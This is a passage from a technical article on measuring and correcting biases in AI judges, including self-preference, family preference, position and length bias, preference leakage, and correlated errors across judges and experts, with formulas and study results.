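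In one experiment, the judges were told who wrote each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labeled with their own name. The false labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports the claim about labels more than the claim about recognition. In its first experiment, the judges evaluated selections instead of text they had written, so writing style could not reveal whose work it was. Self-preference was no longer significant after the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. In the second experiment, labeling identical material "self" or "other" shifted the judges' verdicts.

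Recognition may still matter when judges see text they have written. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges which outputs were their own and found that self-preference was concentrated in the ones they identified correctly, especially on coding tasks. But a judge might be more likely to claim an output it already rates highly, in which case the preference would lead to the recognition.

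The other main explanation is familiarity, which researchers measure by how predictable a text is to the judge. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and $p_t$ is the probability the judge assigns to token $t$ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the judge, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own outputs.

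*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that nearly all the judges tested gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. On this account, self-preference is a side effect of a general preference for predictable text, so a judge would also favour text from other models that write similarly.

Later studies suggest that familiarity is part of the explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. Pombal and co-workers still found self-preference among the most predictable outputs on coding tasks, though very little on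 HealthBench. Predictable text may also be better, because clear and conventional writing is easier to predict. Determining how much of the 61% is bias would require an experiment that changes predictability while holding quality fixed.

The cause of self-preference matters to a developer mainly because it determines which fix will work. Removing model names from the responses prevents bias caused by the names, but a judge that favors familiar text would still do so.

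### Using other models as the reference

The simplest way to separate bias from quality is the calculation with the 70% and 62% figures. Chen, Wang and co-workers call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge. If $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between two answers, $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability, then

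$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b)] - \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta)]$$

The first term is the judge's self-win rate, and the second is the rate an unbiased judge would give. The team estimated the unbiased rate by majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on 500 items from each of three datasets, which covered general instructions, translation and truthfulness.

As a check on this reference, people judged 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. They chose the larger model 63% of the time and the reference models chose it 66% of the time, but the people and the reference models agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. The reference therefore seems better suited to estimating an overall win rate than to showing which verdicts were biased.

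The same bias also produces different DBG scores depending on how closely matched the models are. Raising a 62% win rate to 70% takes a bias of $b \approx 0.36$, which gives a DBG score of 8 points. If the judge's answers were good enough to win 95% of the time, the same bias would raise their win rate only to about 96.5%, a score of 1.5 points. A developer comparing several judges should therefore pair each with an opponent of similar strength.

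Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time, so if they deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but the small model may have been guessing. When a strong model's answers deserve to win more than half the time, random errors pull its measured win rate down towards 50%, which can hide a real bias.

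The DBG score also assumes that the reference models' biases are small or cancel out. If they favor the judge's style as much as the judge does, the score won't detect the bias. For specialist work, a developer can avoid this problem by using expert labels as the reference.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used other models to find pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and the team treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders for 74.1% of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 19.3%.

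Each figure needs a baseline, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers will rarely pick the same one both times. The team therefore measured how often each judge picked a designated answer both times from pairs of equal answers written by two other models. This baseline was 43.4% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting it gives a self-preference of about +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat and −23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral, so a developer should be prepared for a bias in either direction.

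The team argues that this baseline also removes general preferences for length or style, but it doesn't seem to. Each answer in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that writes and prefers long answers would still appear to favour itself. The method also depends on which answers the two scoring models rate as equal in quality. When three experts grouped difficult cases, they agreed with the scoring models on about 80% of pairs.

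### Using tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code have answer keys, so a developer can see when a judge has picked its own answer wrongly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against the same seven opponents. They looked mainly at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two rates:

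$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{picks own answer, which is right}}{\text{picks own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{picks own answer, which is wrong}}{\text{own answer is wrong}}$$

On competition mathematics, about 97% of the self-preference shown by Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model, was legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

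The two figures are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 such pairs. It picks its own answer in 902 of those 950 pairs, and in 43 of the 50 pairs where it is wrong. About 95% of its choices in its own favor are then legitimate, even though it misjudges 86% of the pairs where it is wrong. Its overall win rate would be almost correct, but it would be of little use for finding errors in its own work.

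More accurate models were generally more accurate judges too, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore recommend testing how well a model does a task before using it to judge that task. They expect self-preference to carry over to open-ended work, which often contains facts or calculations that someone can check. This is plausible, but a legal memo can get every fact right and still reach a poor judgement, and testing a model on mathematics would not show whether it can detect that.

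A more basic problem with the harmful rate is that it also counts mistakes unrelated to authorship. If a model works out 12 for a problem whose answer is 15, it will probably choose a solution that ends in 12, whoever wrote it.

### Comparing wrong answers with other wrong answers

The Evaluator Quality Baseline addresses this problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, take questions that the judge got wrong and find another model that also got them wrong. They then replace the judge's answer with the other model's and run the comparison again. For a question $x$ with a correct answer $r$, the measure is

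$$\Delta(x) = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer over } r) - P(\text{judge picks another's wrong answer over } r)$$

The question is equally hard for the judge in both cases, but the judge can favour itself only in the first. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a reference judge preferred the other answer. The table gives some of the results, and its middle column can be calculated from the other two.

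| Judge and task | Picks its own wrong or worse answer | Picks another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The last row concerns one of the sets of articles that Panickssery's team used. In the new test, GPT-4 was less likely to pick a weaker summary of its own than one by another model. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, as did both models on the other set of articles. The best-known early evidence for self-preference therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2024, at least when the judge's own summary was worse.

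Over 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. This average is weaker evidence than it seems, because the earlier measure counted every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as bias, so even a judge that picked at random would have scored 50%. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, from judges that favoured the other model's wrong answer. On mathematics, the average reduction was 98.8%, but the reduction for Qwen2.5-72B was only 63%.

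Roytburg and colleagues found that a real preference remained for several of the larger models, including most of the Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. Some of these results rest on very few cases, because strong models make few mistakes. The mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 questions.

The method assumes that the two wrong answers are about equally bad. If the judge's own answer has a subtle slip and the other model's is obviously absurd, the judge will look biased for making a sensible choice. A judge is also likely to prefer the wrong result it would reach itself. Repeating the analysis with only the cases where both models gave the same wrong answer produced similar results, though with more uncertainty. Family preference could cause the opposite error. If the substitute answer comes from a sibling model and the judge favours that answer too, the difference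 between the two rates will be too small.

### Measuring family preference with a crossed panel

To measure family preference, a developer can have judges from several families compare answers from those families. Awuni and co-workers did this with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, using models of different sizes so that no judge judged its own answers. Each family's judge compared every pairing of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. An answer got one point for winning in both orders and half a point if the verdict changed with the order.

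One might look for family preference by checking whether the Qwen judge gives Qwen more points than it gives the other families. This repeats the mistake of the raw self-win rate, because Qwen's answers may be better. The team instead compared how many points Qwen's answers got from the Qwen judge with how many they got from the other three judges. If $P(j,f)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gives to family $f$, the score is

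$$\text{FPS}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The quality of family $f$'s answers affects both terms equally, so it cancels out. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference, in points | Naive comparison, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
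| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Qwen and Yi have the same preference for their own family's answers. The naive comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen had the best answers and Yi the worst. The average family preference across the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

The score compares each judge with the other judges, so it misses any preference that all the families share, such as one for bulleted lists. If the Gemma judge were better than the others at recognizing real merits in Gemma's answers, the score would also count that as bias. To test for this, the team added blind human labels to the analysis for a subset of pairs, and the effect of sharing a family hardly changed. However, the human labels were fairly noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds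 of the items.

The size of the effect depends on the design. It fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge and ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 across 72 versions of the analysis, though it was positive in all of them. The models tested were open models from 2024, answering general questions in English. The results are good evidence that family preference exists, but a developer can't assume that a current judge would show the same amount in medicine or law.

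### Position, length and fluency

Position bias is the easiest of these errors to detect, because the developer only has to swap the two outputs and count how often the verdict changes. Some changes come from ordinary uncertainty. If a judge picks the better answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, its two verdicts will differ with probability

$$2p(1-p) \leq 0.5$$

Random choice would change a judge's verdict on about half of the pairs when the answers are swapped, so a judge whose verdict changes more often than that must be following the order to some extent. In the crossed panel, verdicts changed on 55.4% of pairs overall and on 78.8% for Gemma. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, the rate of change is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so Gemma's rate corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time. A rate below 50% doesn't rule out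 an order effect, since either answer order or random variation could produce it. The developer should also check that the judge picks the first answer close to half the time.

Bias toward longer answers is harder to measure, because a longer answer is sometimes better. A developer can compare how often the judge and the experts pick the longer answer. If the judge picks it 75% of the time and the experts pick it 65% of the time, the judge's excess preference for length is 10 points, not the 25 points above an even split. A developer can also calculate the judge's agreement with the experts separately for pairs where the experts chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one. Much lower agreement where the experts chose the shorter answer would suggest that the judge gives too much weight to length.

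Length can also be confused with self-preference when a judge's own model writes unusually long answers. To separate the two, a developer can fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from who wrote each answer, which one the experts preferred and the difference in their lengths. Awuni and colleagues included length in a similar regression, along with estimates of quality and style, and the effect of the judge and writer sharing a model family didn't shrink.

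A fluent answer may also beat a correct one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case by giving judges a right and a wrong answer in different languages. When the question was in English, most judges favoured English, meaning they were right more often when the correct answer was the English one. The language of the answers generally mattered more than the language of the question. Perplexity explained only a little of the preference for English. Its correlation with the judges' preferences was about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judges favoured English even when the two answers were equally predictable.

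A developer can run a similar check within one language. For instance, an editor could polish the weaker of two clinical notes without changing its content, and the developer could see whether the judge switches its preference to that note more often than the physicians do. This check matters most when the best specialists write tersely or in a second language.

### How well the remedies work

Judging each pair in both orders deals with position bias, but it doesn't reduce self-preference. It hides some of it, because every pair whose verdict changes with the order becomes a tie. In the crossed panel, family preference was 6.7 points across all pairs but 21.1 points among pairs with a consistent verdict. The higher figure isn't a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs come disproportionately from particular judges. Still, a low family-preference score is clearly weak evidence of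 fairness when the judge's verdicts often change with the order.

**Hiding authorship.** Removing model names is easy and worth doing, because the names can change a judge's verdict on identical text, but it isn't enough on its own. The judges in the study by Chen, Wei and co-workers didn't know who had written the answers, and some of them still measurably preferred their own after Roytburg's team applied the stricter baseline.

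Paraphrasing both outputs in the same style with another model removes some of the features that a judge might recognise or find familiar. When Chen, Wang and co-workers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite answers in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A humorous style lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.4 to 5.9. The rewriting model could also change the content, which is a serious risk in specialist work. For example, a physician's "may" and "should" are different recommendations, and a paraphrase that makes a doubtful answer sound confident would create a new error. I would be reluctant to call paraphrasing a remedy for expert material unless a specialist checks a sample of the rewritten text.

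Chen, Wei and co-workers found that AI judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and even less often when they were models trained to reason at length. Under the stricter baseline, however, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen models became more biased, so reasoning may make a judge more accurate without reducing its self-preference.

**Excluding the judge's family.** The most direct remedy for family preference is to use a judge from a third family, which can't favour either candidate for being from its own. The 6.7-point average is a rough estimate of the preference this would remove. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across all four families. If too few suitable judges remain, the next best option is to balance the panel so that each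 candidate has one related judge.

Yang, Hu and co-workers had judges choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of the five deciding the winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average across four models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The bias of the other three must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the team calculated the overall figure. The method is reasonable to try because it didn't noticeably reduce the judges' ability to spot clearly better answers, but it leaves most of the bias in place. Giving the five criteria equal votes could also be a mistake in medicine, where an answer with the wrong dose should lose even if it is clear and logical.

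**Correcting against human labels.** Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested several remedies on pairs that people had already labelled, where one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than the other one. The difference was 17.8 points with no remedy, 15.6 with reasoning and 18.7 with paraphrasing. It fell to 7.3 when they used a separate set of examples to estimate the judge's bias and adjust its verdicts. This correction looks like the most promising remedy that keeps the same judge, and a developer with an expert panel already has suitable labels for it. As with the choice of prompt, the items used to estimate the correction need to be separate from those used to test it.

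### When a judge's taste passes into another model

The last remedy came from research on a different problem. A developer may use one model to produce training data for a second, then use the first to evaluate the second. Because the second model has learned the first one's tendencies, the evaluation may favour it even though the first model is not judging its own text. Li and co-workers call this preference leakage.

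In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, and then had the three original models judge the students against each other. The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. If $W(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the excess for student $i$ is

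$$\frac{W(i,i) - A}{A}, \qquad A = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}$$

and the score is the average excess for the two students being compared. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the leakage score for students based on Mistral-7B was 23.6%. If the two students were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the time when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the score was close to zero, perhaps because those two models have similar preferences. Leakage is therefore not inevitable, but a near-zero score could also mean that both judges share a bias.

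These scores come from students that learned to imitate the teachers' text. The effect was much smaller when the teachers only supplied preference labels. The team first trained a student on human-written data, sampled two answers to each prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. They then trained the student on those choices with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. The leakage score was 5.2%. At that level, a student evenly matched with its rival would win about 53% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 47% of those judged by the other.

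This is reassuring for someone who only wants an AI judge to provide labels, but the evidence is limited to one student model, one pair of judges and two sets of test questions, with scores of 7.7% and 2.7%. The experiment didn't test training that repeatedly rewards a model for scoring well with the same judge, which might pass on more of the judge's preferences.

Using a different version of the teacher as the judge only partly reduced the leakage. The leakage score was 8.9% for models from the same series, such as GPT-4o as teacher and GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and 2.8% for more distantly related models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing in other training data reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold. Developers who use a public model often don't know what its makers trained it on, so they may not know that it is related to the judge.

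Asking the judge whether it recognises the student's writing won't reveal the problem either. The three judges did no better than chance at this, although a small classifier trained for the purpose correctly identified a student's teacher 82% of the time. The students' writing evidently carries traces of their teachers' style that affect the judges' verdicts even though the judges can't identify the source. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic features, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

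A developer who trains a model on an AI judge's labels should use a different evaluator to test it. An expert panel is the safest choice, because a second AI judge may have learned from the same data as the first. If the panel can label only about 200 pairs, the developer can have the original judge label the same pairs and compare the win rates. If the new model wins 70% of comparisons according to the original judge but only 55% according to the experts, it has probably learned traits that the judge favors more than the experts do.

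## Estimating the accuracy of both sources without an answer key

Expert labels are the safest check on an AI judge, but experts also make mistakes, and a judge's rate of agreement with them doesn't show how many. If at least three raters label the same items, a developer can sometimes estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they agree with one another, without assuming that any rater is always right. This method typically assumes that the raters' errors are independent, an assumption that AI judges often violate.

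### Three raters and three agreement rates

Suppose that one output in each pair really is better, and that the developer shows the outputs in random order, so A and B are each correct half the time. Rater $i$ picks the better output with probability $p_i$, and the raters' errors are independent. Let

$$a_i = 2p_i - 1$$

so that $a_i$ is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. The two-rater agreement formula then simplifies to

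$$2P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) - 1 = a_i a_j$$

One agreement rate gives only the product of two unknown values. Three raters give three products, which are enough to solve for each value:

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}}$$

Suppose two experts agree with each other on 68% of pairs and each agrees with the judge on 74%. The products are 0.36 for the two experts and 0.48 for either expert with the judge. The judge's value is $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.48/0.36} = 0.8$, so the judge is right 90% of the time. Each expert's value is $0.48/0.8 = 0.6$, so each expert is right 80% of the time. A developer who used one expert's labels as the answer key would have estimated the judge's accuracy at 74%.

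The agreement rates also fit an AI judge that is right 10% of the time and experts who are right 20% of the time. To rule this out, the developer has to assume that the raters do better than chance. That assumption is usually safe, but it would have been wrong for paediatricians in 2001 on a set of questions about when to introduce peanut.

The estimates are also imprecise. In this example, the margin of error on the judge's 90% is about 11 points with 100 items and 5 points with 400. The margin is much larger when the experts barely agree, because the calculation divides by the product of their $a$ values. The researchers in the TASTE study agreed on 53% of pairs before discussion, which gives a product of 0.06. If the true rate were 56%, the product would double and the judge's estimated $a$ would fall by nearly a third.

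### When raters share mistakes

Suppose the panel has two AI judges and one expert. The judges agree with each other on 90% of pairs, and each agrees with the expert on 68%. If all the errors are independent, the judges are right about 95% of the time and the expert about 70%.

But the same figures fit an expert who is right 90% of the time and two judges who are each right only 72.5% of the time. Judges with that accuracy would agree on just 60% of pairs if their errors were independent, but they would agree on 90% if both were wrong on 22.5% of pairs and exactly one was wrong on another 10%.

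| | If errors are independent | If the judges share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Each judge's accuracy | 95% | 72.5% |
| Both judges wrong | 0.3% of pairs | 22.5% of pairs |
| Chance that the judges are right when both disagree with the expert | Over 99% | 25% |

More items would not help, because both explanations predict the same votes. Calculating the three accuracies takes all three agreement rates, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent.

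A second expert would partly test whether the errors are independent. If they all were, two experts with 70% accuracy would agree on about 58% of pairs. If the experts agree on 82%, some errors must be shared, but we can't tell from this whether the experts or the judges share them. The experts could be right 90% of the time while the judges share mistakes, or the judges could be right 95% of the time while the experts are right 70% of the time and share mistakes.

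The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the panel. Both judges disagree with the expert on 27% of pairs in this example, so 100 pairs would include about 27 such cases. Specialists with more time could review 20 of them. The specialists should side with the judges on nearly all 20 if the errors are independent, and on about five if the judges share mistakes. This check works only if the specialists don't share the mistakes of either side.

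The calculation also assumes that each pair has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) discusses ambiguous items, for which this may not be true. In the earlier example of doctors split 70–30 between thorough and brief treatment plans, the calculation gives the doctors an accuracy of 70% and a judge that always favours thoroughness an accuracy of 100%, although none of these labels is a mistake.

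### Latent class models

The three-rater calculation works when the two labels are equally common and each rater recognises both equally well. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method, developed for errors in patient records. The method allows any number of labels and gives each rater a separate table of error rates. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true label is a category that nobody observes.

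The procedure starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional ones. Next, it uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item:

$$P(\text{item } i \text{ has true label } k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,x_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is, $x_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave to item $i$, and $\theta^{(j)}_{k,x}$ is how often rater $j$ gives label $x$ when the true label is $k$. The procedure repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

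In effect, more accurate raters get more weight. Suppose two experts who are each right 80% of the time choose A, and an AI judge that is right 90% of the time chooses B. The odds are $4 \times 4 = 16$ to 9 in favour of A, a probability of 64%. If the judge were right 95% of the time, the odds would be 19 to 16 in favour of B.

This weighting makes shared mistakes more dangerous, because the method assumes that errors are independent once the true label is fixed. In the example with two judges and one expert, whenever both judges disagreed with the expert, the method would assign a probability of over 99% to the judges being right. If the judges share mistakes, they are wrong in three-quarters of those cases.

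*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a similar example with three raters, where assuming independence assigns a near-certain probability to the wrong label even though each rater's error rates are correct. The paper also proves that an aggregator that assumes independence can keep getting a constant share of labels wrong however many judges are added, even when every judge beats chance. Its alternative adds a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together. This did better than the classical methods on three real datasets with six AI judges, but it still assumes that the dependence takes a particular mathematical form.

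**Repeated answers from one judge.** A developer might try to get three raters by asking the same model three times. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Seven open models each judged whether 250 answers matched a reference answer, ten times under three different prompts. People had already labelled every case.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, $N$ verdicts carry as much information as

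$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the balanced half of the benchmark, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Even a thousand verdicts would be worth no more than two, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$.

A latent class model that assumes the ten verdicts are independent counts ten identical verdicts as near-proof that they are correct. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted wrong answers never contained the value from the human labels. Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between verdicts, which raised the share of intervals containing the true value to 90% on the balanced data. Their model needs at least five verdicts per item when the correlation is unknown.

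The corrected model assumes that the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and it works poorly when the difference is small. Under one prompt, the smallest judge accepted about 88% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones. The model also depends on how it assumes verdicts are spread across items. It can't distinguish a wrong answer that the judge accepts ten times out of ten from a correct one, so its estimate of how many such wrong answers there are depends entirely on that assumption.

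**Judge-aware ranking.** When the goal is to rank several systems, a developer can estimate the quality of the systems and the judges together. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry formula with a sensitivity $\gamma_k$ for each judge:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

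If system $i$ is one point better than system $j$, a judge with $\gamma = 2$ prefers it 88% of the time and a judge with $\gamma = 0.2$ only 55% of the time. The estimation gives less weight to judges whose choices hardly follow the common ranking. In simulations with unequal judges, ignoring these differences produced biased scores, and more data narrowed the confidence intervals around those scores without removing the bias.

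A high $\gamma$ means that a judge follows the common ranking closely, but Xu and colleagues warn against reading it as correctness. Their formula assumes that all the judges are assessing the same quality and differ only in how accurately they assess it, so an expert who values something the others miss will look like a poor judge.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one program is correct but terse and another is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct program 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. When their preferences are pooled, the correct program wins only 31% of the time, so the buggy one ranks higher, and collecting more comparisons only makes that ranking look more certain. Yu and colleagues add a term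 for systematic disagreement, which would show that the expert's ranking differs from the consensus, but the developer would still have to know which of the three is the expert.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Part of that gap probably arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would fall for them too. But more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

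A measure of how much two raters' errors overlap should account for their accuracy, since two very accurate raters will agree often even if they make different errors. For choices between two options, a researcher can adapt Cohen's kappa by setting the chance rate to how often independent raters of the same accuracy would agree. For the two judges with 72.5% accuracy, that rate is about 60%. They actually agree 90% of the time, so their overlap is $(0.90 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or 0.75. Calculating this requires each rater's accuracy, so a developer can do it only on items that have an answer key, and must assume that the overlap is similar on the items that don't.

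In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to use the models' probabilities and applied it to 130 models. Overlap again rose with accuracy among models from different developers. They also had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy. A judge from an unrelated family therefore avoids family preference but may still overrate a model that makes similar mistakes.

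#### What a jury adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how these overlaps affect a jury. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for repeated verdicts, the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

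The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The jury was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Results on preference labels were similar. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the nine votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge. That comparison slightly understates the value of a jury, because a developer without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best, and a jury protects against choosing a bad one.

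More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the sentence task, slightly worse than a simple majority. Across all four of Kohli's datasets, the best stable method closed only about 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Choosing judges from different developers wasn't enough to make them independent. Models from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, but the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

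The sentence task may exaggerate the problem, because people disagree on many of its items. If the judges all choose a label that 40 of the 100 people also chose, Kohli's method counts it as a shared error. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were still worth only 2.67. Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six votes. That estimate is probably too high, because the "correct" label was the majority vote of the same crowd.

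Newer judges have the same difficulty with matters of taste. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, predict where people would prefer an advertisement to appear in a chatbot's answer. The best judge matched the human label, which could be a tie, 48% of the time when the advertisement was marked as sponsored and 50% when it wasn't. A small Qwen model trained on the study's human labels for other conversations reached 51% and 56%. Even the eight judges' majority vote was significantly less accurate than the small model in both conditions.

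Nearly all of the eight judges favoured putting the advertisement at the end, whether or not it was marked. People preferred the end only when it was marked, and otherwise preferred a place late in the answer. The judges therefore seem to have shared a bias, even though their moderate agreement with each other, with an average kappa of about 0.4, might suggest that their errors were fairly independent.

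#### Do experts and AI judges share mistakes?

An AI judge's errors may overlap less with an expert's than with another model's. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined which ratings of news summaries were hard for eight people and for 17 small open models. A rating counted as hard when the raters' scores were far from what the summary's overall quality and each rater's strictness predicted. The three human experts' and the larger models' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but their hard cases had a correlation of only 0.09.

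This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to apply the three-rater calculation to two experts and one judge. But it isn't evidence that their errors are independent, because the measure reflects inconsistency within each group. If all the experts and models confidently made the same mistake, such as following outdated guidelines, the item would look easy for both groups. Two experts and one judge are still probably a better panel than one expert and two judges, provided the experts work separately and didn't train in the same place.

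### Why repeatability is no substitute

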